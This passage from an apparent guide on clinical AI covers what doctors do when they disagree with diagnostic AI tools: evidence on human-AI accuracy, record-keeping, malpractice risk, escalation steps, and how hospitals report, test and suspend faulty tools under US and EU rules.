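Newer medical studies have found similar results. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalyzed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings, scoring how close each stated probability came to the truth. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. For melanomas with basic AI support, for example, clinicians' average score rose by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1 but remained 0.021 below the AI's. Physicians who used *RareLens*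 (2026), a model for rare diseases, also improved a great deal but didn't do as well as the model alone. Goh's and Everett's trials also didn't show doctors with GPT-4 doing better than GPT-4 alone.

Emanuel and colleagues blame people's tendency to distrust algorithms, even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and the skill doctors may lose as they rely on AI. The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study in which endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the drop.

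The essay's authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of them also have a financial stake: Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better diagnostic scores don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it can't show how AI alone would have done.

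Involving a doctor doesn't have to reduce the accuracy of a better-performing AI. In Kong and colleagues' model, someone who weighs both sources of evidence correctly is never less accurate than the AI alone. Zöller and colleagues found that combining an LLM's list of diagnoses with one physician's was more accurate than using either list alone. However, a formula combined the lists, so doctors had no chance to reject good advice.

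In the disagreement calculation, following the AI every time gives 900 right answers per 1,000 patients. A doctor who overrode it in all 260 disagreements would get 800. A doctor who overrode it in only 60, for specific reasons, and was right in 45 of those would get 930 (900 + 45 − 15). Overrides help only if doctors are right in more than half of them. Khosravi and Huo's results suggest that doctors don't yet choose their overrides well enough, at least when reading images with no incentive to state a reason.

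In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Parsons and Rodman defend the doctor's authority while accepting that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks (summarized in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks this patient should take, and often there is no single correct choice. They see the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows." In their view, a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences.

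The AMA has a similar view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practicing medicine, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

This argument is good for treatment but weaker for diagnosis. An 85-year-old who would refuse surgery may not want the scan that leads to it, and accuracy figures can't settle that choice. But whether a scan shows a clot has a right answer, and being accountable for the diagnosis doesn't make a doctor more likely to get it right. A doctor can also be accountable for a decision to follow the AI.

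It seems sensible to treat an AI's finding differently from the decision about what to do about it. Where a hospital has shown that a tool beats its own doctors on similar patients, a doctor who rejects the tool's finding should have to give a specific reason or get a second reader. The doctor and patient should still decide what to do about the finding. Where the hospital has no such evidence, as is still usual, there is little basis for giving the AI the final say on either.

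### What to write down

A record of the decision needs four items.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | A copy of the full answer: pneumonia first, home with antibiotics |
| Version | The tool, the model version, the date and time, and the question the doctor typed |
| Reason | "Right calf 4 cm larger than left. I had not given the model this finding" |
| Action | Scan of the lung arteries today, with antibiotics in the meantime |

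The doctor has to copy the model's output because the model may give a different answer if someone asks again, and the vendor may have replaced that version before anyone reviews the case. "Clinical judgment" is a poor entry under "Reason" because nobody can check it. The doctor should write the reason before the scan result comes back, because people easily misremember how sure they were once they know the result.

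Clinicians need to record reasons for accepting AI diagnoses as well as for overriding them. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance perspective in South Africa, advises doctors to note why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next. If only overrides require an explanation, accepting becomes the quicker choice. One line is enough for an accepted output that needed a close check, and routine acceptances of low-risk suggestions could be left unexplained.

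### Malpractice risk

A doctor can face a legal claim for following the AI or for rejecting it. Following it doesn't automatically meet the standard of care, particularly if the doctor skipped an examination because the software flagged it as unnecessary. If the doctor rejects it, the patient's lawyer can point to the warning that the doctor dismissed.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge such decisions. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

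| What the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Doctors did worst when they rejected an AI recommendation of standard care, because they then departed from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, doctors did about equally well whether they accepted or rejected it.

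The researchers also surveyed 248 physicians in Germany, where court-appointed experts have great influence. They too rated a doctor lower for rejecting AI advice to give standard care than for accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). But a doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice received an average rating of 5.79, and the difference from 6.03 could be due to chance. The study used only one story, in which the patient always came to harm, and collected ratings rather than verdicts. Another report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), also describes research that found a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit for doctors who disagree with AI.

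Real cases are still scarce. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to the health-management journal HSJ. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, says its cover still applies when staff use AI in unapproved ways to treat NHS patients as part of their jobs. It won't fund a defence against criminal charges of gross negligence.

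*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state legislation to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. These are only proposals, so US doctors can't currently count on such protection. Even if the proposals became law, "used as intended" might not cover a doctor who ignored a swollen calf because the model's output didn't account for it.

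Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* that people held the hospital more responsible for harm to a patient when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. People also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action when AI was involved. Their reaction was milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

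People may not act after an injury as they say they would. If the finding holds, though, hospitals have a reason unrelated to accuracy to keep a doctor involved. A hospital that let AI work alone on a task where it was safer might injure fewer patients but face more complaints per injury.

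## Escalating a disagreement about a patient

A doctor can settle many disagreements with an AI without help, by finding a wrong input or ordering one more test. Hospitals should decide in advance which disagreements doctors must escalate, because a doctor on a busy shift may put off an awkward phone call.

### When to escalate

A discrepancy should leave the first clinician's hands in any of these situations:

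- A wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and the disagreement remains after the clinician has rechecked the data.
- The question is outside the clinician's competence, for example because the model has named a rare disease that a family doctor can't assess.
- Two clinicians disagree about what to do next.

Escalating every disagreement would be unworkable. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the software's results differed from the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21%). An outside radiologist reviewed all 5,289 and found a clinically relevant missed finding in only 47. In *Cervical Cancer Screening in the HPV-Vaccinated and Digital Era*, Galani, Zikopoulos and colleagues (2025) suggest that a person re-examine every case where the AI and the expert differ, but they put the usual rate of disagreement below 5%.

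A hospital can list the diagnoses that always count as serious, such as clots, strokes, heart attacks and sepsis. England's healthcare safety investigators (HSIB, 2019) found no nationally agreed list of unexpected scan findings that should trigger an alert, though some hospitals had written their own.

### Keeping the patient safe in the meantime

Until someone settles the disagreement, staff should choose the safer, reversible option. For the breathless woman with the swollen calf, that means keeping her in hospital on a monitor.

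Sometimes no option is safe. A clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding, but a stroke patient loses brain tissue while waiting for it. In that case, the doctor should skip the intermediate steps and call the stroke specialist at once.

### Whom to ask, and how soon

The usual sequence has four steps:

1. Recheck the inputs, including whether the results belong to this patient.
2. Ask a second clinician who hasn't seen the AI output.
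3. Call the specialist or senior doctor responsible for the patient.
4. If the patient still seems at risk, use the chain of command, which means calling the next person up in authority until someone resolves the problem.

The time limits below are suggestions and don't come from any guideline. They run from the moment the clinician notices the disagreement.

| Step | Life at risk now (possible stroke) | Could turn dangerous today (possible clot, patient stable) | Safe for days (suspicious mole) |
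|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the inputs | While help is on its way | 10 minutes | Same day |
| Second clinician | Skip | 20 minutes | 2 working days |
| Specialist or senior doctor | Immediately | 30 minutes | 1 week |
| Next person up | After 5 minutes without an answer | 1 hour | 2 weeks |

The second clinician should hear the facts of the case but neither the AI's diagnosis nor the first doctor's. Ideally, they also examine the patient, since a colleague who only reads the same notes may repeat the same mistake. Once they have given an opinion, the first doctor can reveal both diagnoses.

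At that point, it seems better to say which diagnosis came from the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Their correction rate was 19.1% when they knew which of the two had made the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. They saw the marks either way, so the study doesn't test a blind second opinion. The case for a blind second opinion rests on the evidence that people who see an AI's answer first tend to agree with it.

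Senior clinicians are more likely to be right when they reject an AI's diagnosis, but they can still be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI's diagnosis and rejected it 104 times. Professors' final diagnoses were right in 11 of 26 of these cases, senior residents' in 14 of 30 and junior residents' in only 8 of 48. The AI was very accurate on these images, so clinicians would probably be right more often when rejecting a weaker tool's diagnosis.

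In one study of stomach biopsies in Wales, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, at least two expert pathologists settled each disagreement by discussing it and ordering further laboratory tests where useful.

### What to say on the phone

Many hospitals use a handover format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). It suits calls to escalate a disagreement because it ends with a request.

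| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | "I'm worried that a 58-year-old woman in the emergency department has a clot in her lung. Our AI tool recommends sending her home." |
| Background | "She's been breathless for three days. Her right calf is 4 cm larger than her left. Her D-dimer is normal, and she has no history of bleeding." |
| Assessment | "She's at too high a risk for a normal D-dimer to rule out a clot. A colleague who hadn't seen the AI's answer also suspects one." |
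| Recommendation | "I'd like a scan of her lung arteries within the hour. Do you agree, or can you see her in the next ten minutes?" |

A caller who only says "I wanted to let you know" may hang up without a decision. The caller should repeat the agreed plan back and write down the time and the other person's name.

### A nurse or junior doctor who disagrees with everyone

Suppose a senior doctor agrees with the AI that a patient can go home, but the nurse thinks she is too ill. The doctor's agreement may add little if the doctor read the AI's answer first. The nurse should name the worrying finding and ask the doctor to come and see the patient. If the doctor refuses and the danger remains, the nurse should tell the doctor that they are calling the next person up the chain of command, and then make the call.

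Even if seniors are usually right and most of these calls are false alarms, the calls are worth making when a mistake could kill someone. Suppose the senior is right nine times out of ten and each call takes five minutes. Ten calls would take 50 minutes and catch one dangerous mistake.

### An AI warning that everyone wants to dismiss

Two clinicians who agree that an AI's warning is wrong can both be mistaken. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans for bleeding in the skull. The AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them but missed the other eight.

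The best larger-scale evidence comes from breast screening. British screening centres send disagreements between two readers to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested arbitration on past mammograms, with Google's AI replacing the second reader and pairs of readers arbitrating. The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or developed it by the next screening round.

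About 4% of the women whose AI warnings were dismissed by readers had a cancer sooner or later, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study. Some dismissals were understandable, because the AI had marked only the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers whose position was known. The readers could always see the AI's marks, so the study can't show whether they would have dismissed fewer correct warnings if they had first looked without them.

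*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in German screening centres that makes AI warnings harder to ignore. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the alert. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, the software marks the spot and the radiologist has to accept or reject the warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings shown. A second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, and the number of cancers among the rejected warnings is unknown.

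A hospital could copy this for dangerous diagnoses by requiring a second look and a written reason before anyone dismisses a warning. The consultant Sergey Morozov told a radiology congress that somebody should check what radiologists reject (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Some in the audience feared that a recorded disagreement could be used against them, so managers need to make clear that the records are meant to protect patients.

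### No specialist in the building

A doctor on a night shift or in a small clinic may have no second clinician to ask. The doctor should then call a specialist directly by phone or video, on a number the clinic has already agreed with a larger hospital. If the clinic has no scanner, the doctor should call early, because an ambulance may take an hour. The specialist can also decide whether to start treatment before the transfer. The doctor can use a second AI model to look for other conditions to rule out, but it can't examine the patient or take responsibility for sending her home.

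### A patient who brings a chatbot's diagnosis

The doctor should take the history and form an opinion before reading the chatbot's answer, then ask to see the answer and the question the patient typed, because the question may include a symptom the patient forgot to mention. If the chatbot has named a dangerous disease that the doctor can't rule out, the usual triggers for escalation apply. If the doctor can rule it out, it helps to tell the patient which finding makes the disease unlikely and which new symptoms would be a reason to come back.

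### Written rules, and whether anyone has tested them

Few written rules cover what a clinician should do when they disagree with an AI about a patient. The most detailed are in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), which is guidance for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. It grades AI tools by risk, from software that guides the probe, to automatic measurements, to suggested diagnoses, to software that drafts the report. It requires a line-by-line check of drafted reports.

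Elnaeem proposes rules for sonographers who disagree with an AI, but no sonographers have tested them. The sonographer first rechecks the input and repeats the scan or measurement by hand. If the disagreement persists, the sonographer records their own finding as the main result, flags the AI's, and escalates before anyone finalizes the report. An AI result that is more reassuring than the sonographer's view should never lower the recorded level of concern without a physician's review. This last rule is a sensible safeguard, since wrong advice is most tempting when it is reassuring.

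An LLM suggests diagnoses in traditional Chinese medicine on a 26-bed ward at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in use there. Software first compares each suggestion with the patient's symptoms and test results, then a physician with at least three years in the specialty accepts, changes or rejects it. Physicians can override anything. Nurses can reject a suggested task, such as a reminder to take a temperature, but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment. The rules don't cover what happens if the nurse still disagrees after consulting the physician.

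The hospital's liability rules may also discourage overrides, because a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for the harm, but if the clinician and the AI are both wrong, a review divides the responsibility. The hospital's ethics committee approved the framework. The published results cover matters such as how far nurses walked and how satisfied patients were, but they don't show whether the two-step review caught any wrong diagnoses.

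Radiology's older rules for disagreements between people also work well for disagreements with AI. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a radiologist whose final reading differs significantly from a preliminary one should tell the treating clinician "as soon as possible", in a way that reasonably ensures the message arrives. The radiologist can do this by phone, in person, or by electronic message if the recipient acknowledges it, and records who received the message, when and how. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust in England requires a phone call for any finding that threatens life or limb and needs emergency action.

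The newer *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology approved in 2026, gives no comparable steps. It only advises practices to consider whether radiologists should report their agreement or disagreement with the AI.

| Procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Elnaeem's sequence for sonographers | Proposal only |
| Shenzhen's two-step review | In use, but no published test of whether it catches errors |
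| Radiology's rules for changed readings | Professional guidance, written for disagreements between people |
| Arbitration in breast screening | Tested with an AI as second reader, on past mammograms |
| German second look after an AI warning | Studied in real screening, without randomization |

In Warren's study, arbitration with an AI as second reader was about as accurate as the usual process with two human readers, but it moved work to the arbiters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one reader with AI would cut total reading time by 32% but increase arbitration readings by 60%. A hospital that wants staff to escalate disagreements has to give senior doctors time to respond.

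### What to tell the patient

A patient who is waiting for a scan should know why. The doctor might say, "This could be a chest infection or a clot. A computer tool we use rates infection as more likely, but your swollen leg worries me, so I want a scan before you go home."

When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor shouldn't ask the patient to decide which is right. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably judge between the two when they aren't equipped to assess either. Patients can still decide whether they want a scan and which risks they would accept from treatment.

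If staff have already acted on a wrong answer, the patient needs to know what was wrong, whether it affected their care and what happens next. A Royal College of Radiologists working party struggled to reconcile a workable disclosure procedure with patients' right to know about all aspects of their care when it wrote *Professional duty of candour guidance for radiologists* (2022). For urgent findings, the American College of Radiology accepts that it may be right for a radiologist to tell the patient directly if they can't quickly reach the treating clinician.

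### One case from first disagreement to closure

In this invented example, a junior doctor has already written down "clot in the lung" before opening the AI output.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The model puts pneumonia first and recommends discharge because the D-dimer is normal. The doctor keeps the woman on a monitor and decides to call a senior by 18:45 |
| 18:20 | The D-dimer is hers and from today, but the doctor had left the swollen calf out of the question. With the calf included, the model still puts pneumonia first |
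| 18:30 | A colleague who has heard neither diagnosis examines her and suspects a clot |
| 18:40 | The doctor phones the senior doctor on the shift, who trusts the D-dimer and agrees with the AI |
| 18:45 | The doctor tells the senior that the woman still seems to be in danger, and calls the specialist in overall charge that night |
| 18:50 | The specialist orders a scan. Because the scanner will be free in half an hour and she is stable, they hold off on a blood thinner |
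| 19:40 | The radiologist phones to report a clot, and treatment starts |
| 19:55 | The doctor tells the woman what the scan found and why opinions had differed |
| 20:15 | The doctor records the decision, tells the senior the result and reports the tool's answer |

The case closes only when everyone who might act on the old diagnosis knows it has changed. If a nurse has already printed discharge papers that say "pneumonia", someone has to destroy them.

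The escalation would have been justified even if the scan had been clear, because the woman's chance of a clot was high enough to warrant checking. After a clear scan, the doctor would still have had to explain the symptoms in her calf, perhaps by using ultrasound to look for a clot in the leg.

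## Reporting a faulty tool and deciding whether to suspend it

At the end of the woman's case, the doctor reported the tool's answer. The escalation had protected the woman, but the tool could give the same advice about the next breathless patient, perhaps to a doctor who doesn't examine the calf.

Most disagreements don't need a report like this. If the model had put the clot first once it knew about the calf, the fault would have been in the doctor's question. A discrepancy should also become a safety report about the tool when:

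- the output harmed a patient, or would have done if nobody had caught it (a near miss)
- the tool has made the same error before
- the errors fall mostly on one group, such as pregnant women
- the tool's answers changed after an update

Her case was a near miss, because the model still put pneumonia first after the doctor added the finding about her calf. One clinician will rarely see enough patients to recognize the other three situations, so the doctor doesn't need to prove the tool is faulty before reporting it. Someone who reads reports from every ward can look for the pattern.

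The main US guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group of health systems, companies and patient organizations. It takes a similarly broad view, advising hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major decline in performance after an update as patient-safety events.

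### What the report must preserve

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and model version | The product's name, the model behind it and the date of the last update | Investigators can see whether other reports involve the same version |
| Prompt | The doctor's exact words, and any standing instructions the hospital gave the model | Investigators can run exactly the same question again |
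| Inputs | The notes, results and images that the tool received | Investigators can tell whether it had the D-dimer and the calf measurement |
| Full output | The whole answer, including warnings and citations | Investigators can tell whether it contained a warning that staff missed |
| Time | 18:15 | Investigators can match the answer to an update or a software fault |
| Patient group | Age, sex, pregnancy, language, and skin tone if the tool used a photograph | Errors concentrated in one group become visible |
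| Action | Kept her in hospital and ordered a scan | Investigators can tell whether staff followed the advice |
| Outcome | The scan showed a clot, and treatment started the same evening | It separates a near miss from harm |

A busy doctor won't copy all this by hand. A "report this answer" button could save the first five items automatically and leave the doctor to add the rest. The full report contains private medical information, so it should stay in the hospital's own system, and staff should remove any details that identify the patient before sharing it more widely.

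### The route inside a hospital

Every report needs someone at each stage who is responsible for it and has a decision to make, or it may go unread. The times below are suggestions.

| When | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift | The clinician who noticed | Could the tool endanger another patient tonight? If so, phone whoever can switch it off. If not, file the report |
| Next working day | Patient-safety team | How serious is it, are there similar reports, and does an outside body need to know? |
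| Within three days | The person responsible for the tool | Does the error happen again with the same input, and has anything changed? |
| Within a week, or the same day if the error could kill | AI governance committee | Should the hospital warn users, restrict the tool, go back to an earlier version or suspend it? |
| At the same time | Vendor | What caused the error, which other hospitals have it, and when will there be a fix? |
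| Before closing the report | Patient-safety team | Did the fix work, and has someone told the clinician who reported it? |

If the person responsible for the tool can't reproduce an error, that is a poor reason to close the report, because the error may occur in only some runs. If the model gives the dangerous answer in 10% of runs, five reruns will all miss it 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and 20 reruns will all miss it 12% of the time.

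The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals use their existing incident system, name someone to handle AI safety problems, and agree with vendors on how each side will tell the other about faults and updates. They also want the hospital's board to be told about adverse events. Many hospitals may have no committee to receive the report. According to CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI, but under 30% have a formal governance framework. A hospital without a committee can have a senior doctor make the decisions a committee would make, as long as everyone knows who that doctor is.

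None of this guidance is binding. The playbooks that CHAI (2026) released in May offer more detailed help in eight areas, and cover escalation paths, incident reporting, criteria for retiring a tool and contract terms for leaving a vendor. On June 1 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same work. It covers a hospital's governance, data management, efforts to reduce bias, monitoring and training, but it doesn't certify individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital therefore has a process for finding faults, but its certificate doesn't show that a particular tool works. Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, was the first hospital network to earn the certification.

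### Six errors in 400 outputs

Suppose clinicians usually report two serious discrepancies per 1,000 outputs. After an update, they report six in the first 400. At the usual rate the hospital would expect 0.8. The chance of getting at least a given number by luck is:

| Serious discrepancies in 400 outputs | Chance at the usual rate |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 55% |
| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 4.7% |
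| 4 or more | 0.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.14% |
| 6 or more | 0.02% |

Six would arise by chance about once in 5,600 such periods, so luck is a very poor explanation.

Three discrepancies would be much less convincing, especially in a hospital that watches many tools. If it checked 50 tools like this one every month, it would make 600 checks a year, and about 28 would show three or more discrepancies by chance. A threshold of six would produce a false alarm only about once in nine years across all 50 tools, but would be slower to detect a real fault. A hospital can use a low threshold for investigating a tool and a higher one for acting on the number alone.

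The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the update made the tool worse. Staff may have started reporting more of its errors. Suppose the tool had always made six serious errors per 1,000 outputs and clinicians had reported a third of them. If an email about the update prompted them to report every one, the hospital would expect 2.4 reports in 400 outputs. The chance of six or more would then be about 3.5%, which is still low but nearly 200 times the first figure.

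Running the six cases on the old version would unfairly favor it, because the cases were chosen because the new version got them wrong. It is fairer to run both versions on a random set of past cases and have reviewers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. This may take weeks, so if the six errors were missed clots, the hospital should protect patients first and find the cause afterwards.

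### Warn, restrict, go back or suspend

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The error is mild and easy to recognize | Busy people may miss the error anyway |
| Restrict the tool | The error affects one group of patients or one kind of question | Staff have to remember the restriction unless the software enforces it |
| Return to an earlier version | The error began with an update | The old version has its own faults, and the vendor may no longer offer it |
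| Suspend it | The error could kill and clinicians can't reliably spot it, or nobody knows how far it extends | Patients lose whatever help the tool was giving |

Warning clinicians about a fault is the easiest response, but often the weakest. In Qazi's first trial, even physicians trained to evaluate AI did worse when its advice contained planted errors. If a hospital can't trust clinicians to catch an error, a warning probably won't be enough.

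Suspending a tool can also harm patients. Suppose again that doctors alone would catch 80 of 100 clots and that their errors are unrelated to the tool's. An update cuts the tool's sensitivity from 71% to 35%. If doctors use it only to prompt extra scans, they still catch 87 clots (80 + 0.35 × 20), so seven more clots would be missed if it were switched off. If they cancel scans when it finds no clot, they catch only 28 (0.35 × 80), and switching it off would raise that to 80.

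A hospital could therefore ban the second use at once and keep the first. This works only if staff ignore the tool's reassurance, and evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they will. When the condition can be fatal, a short suspension is the safer default until someone has checked how staff use the tool.

The hospital needs to settle the practical details before anything goes wrong. A committee that meets monthly can't suspend a dangerous tool quickly, so one person on each shift needs the authority to do it. Staff need a way to work without the tool. The vendor contract should require notice of updates and, where possible, let the hospital stay on an old version for a while. The committee should also write down the conditions for restoring a suspended tool in advance, because pressure to restore a popular one will start immediately.

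### The Epic Sepsis Model

One well-documented suspension involved the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning tool that missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in an independent test. Agyei treats the case as one where it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring and correcting the tool.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because it was raising spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients while the model stayed the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found the same problem across 24 US hospitals, where the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, an increase easy for staff to notice, around the time the first COVID-19 patients arrived.

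The missed cases were much harder to notice because they triggered no alert, so nurses had nothing to disagree with. The fault became clear only when researchers at the same hospital compared the model's scores with the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays. Epic's own figures had suggested that the model would rank a septic patient above a non-septic one 76% to 83% of the time, but the researchers found 63%. A hospital that relies on staff reports will tend to find tools that raise too many alarms but keep using those that miss patients.

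### Rules for updates

An update can fix one fault and introduce another, so the hospital has to decide separately whether to install the new version and whether to keep using the old one. Researchers at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden built a framework called AEGIS around this distinction. It appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on October 13, 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a preprint from March, set out how it works. The developer keeps a fixed set of test cases that it never uses for training, and runs every new version on them. Rules written in advance then sort the new version into one of four categories:

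| Decision | Meaning | Example from the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | It breaks a safety limit | It detects fewer than 65% of sepsis cases |
| Clinical review | It is close to a limit, or clearly worse than the first approved version | It detects between 65% and 66% |
| Conditional approval | It performs well enough, but the incoming data have begun to change or there is a concern such as bias | 30% to 70% of the model's inputs have shifted significantly |
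| Approve | It passes every check | |

Separately, an alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on new patients, or if more than 90% of its inputs have shifted. The developer can therefore approve a new version and receive an alarm about the old one at the same time.

The researchers tested this on past records of 20,336 intensive-care patients, over 11 rounds of updates. Eight versions passed, one got conditional approval and one went to clinical review. The last failed the rules because it detected only 42.8% of sepsis cases, and the alarm also went off for the version in use. A hospital in that position would have no safe version to use, which is the clearest case for suspending the tool.

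The test was a demonstration with a deliberately ordinary sepsis model and illustrative limits, and no patient's care depended on the result. The preprint's sepsis settings also leave a gap between minor and major changes. If 80% of the inputs have shifted, that shift by itself triggers neither conditional approval nor the alarm. Anyone copying the rules should close that gap. AEGIS supports a decision and doesn't replace the manufacturer's or regulator's approval.

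A hospital can use the basic idea without the software. It can keep a few hundred past cases with confirmed diagnoses, test each new version of an LLM on them before staff use it, and decide in advance what result would block the update. The vendor shouldn't see the cases, or the model might do well only because its developers trained it on them.

### Looking back for patients already affected

Suspending the tool protects future patients, but a patient it has already assessed may be at home with a missed clot. If the six reports covered only a third of the errors, the same 400 outputs would contain another 12.

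1. Find out when the faulty version went live, and list every patient whose output came from it. If nobody knows when the fault began, start from the last date on which the tool passed a test.
2. Pick out those for whom the fault could matter. For missed clots, this means breathless patients whom the tool put at low risk, whether or not the doctor agreed.
3. Put patients who went home without a scan at the top, the most recent first, because they may still be treatable.
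4. Have a clinician read each record without relying on the AI output, and call back anyone who may still be in danger.
5. Tell patients who came to harm what happened, and add their cases to the original report.

The first step depends on stored outputs. If doctors used a chatbot on their own phones, the hospital has no list of patients and can only ask staff which patients they remember using it for.

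### Reporting outside the hospital in the United States

A single hospital may see only one near miss from a fault that affects 50 hospitals. The Joint Commission and CHAI therefore recommend sending reports that don't identify patients to an independent body that can compare them. Hospitals can already do this voluntarily through a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports from many hospitals.

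The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they fear that new rules would hold back innovation, and confidentiality does make it easier to admit mistakes. But hospitals with poor oversight will probably report least. The reports can reveal a fault but not how common it is.

Some reports are compulsory if the tool is a regulated medical device. Under FDA rules, a hospital has ten working days to tell both FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. Doctors' private offices are exempt from these duties. Manufacturers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action to prevent serious harm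 to the public.

Hospitals may report a near miss to FDA but don't have to. FDA's reporting system is even less suited to a slow decline in accuracy. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse events linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and judged the system "insufficient" for assessing these devices, partly because a gradual decline isn't an adverse event. A tool could go from missing 10% of clots to missing 20% without any single case looking like a malfunction.

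### Reporting in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to monitor the high-risk AI tools they use and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think that a tool poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay and suspend the tool's use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

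Like Article 14, these duties won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028. The amendments postponing them became law on July 27, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers hospitals as well as developers. A tool already on the market before August 2, 2028 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, though a stricter rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A hospital using two similar tools in 2029 could therefore have a legal duty to suspend only one of them, even if both were faulty.

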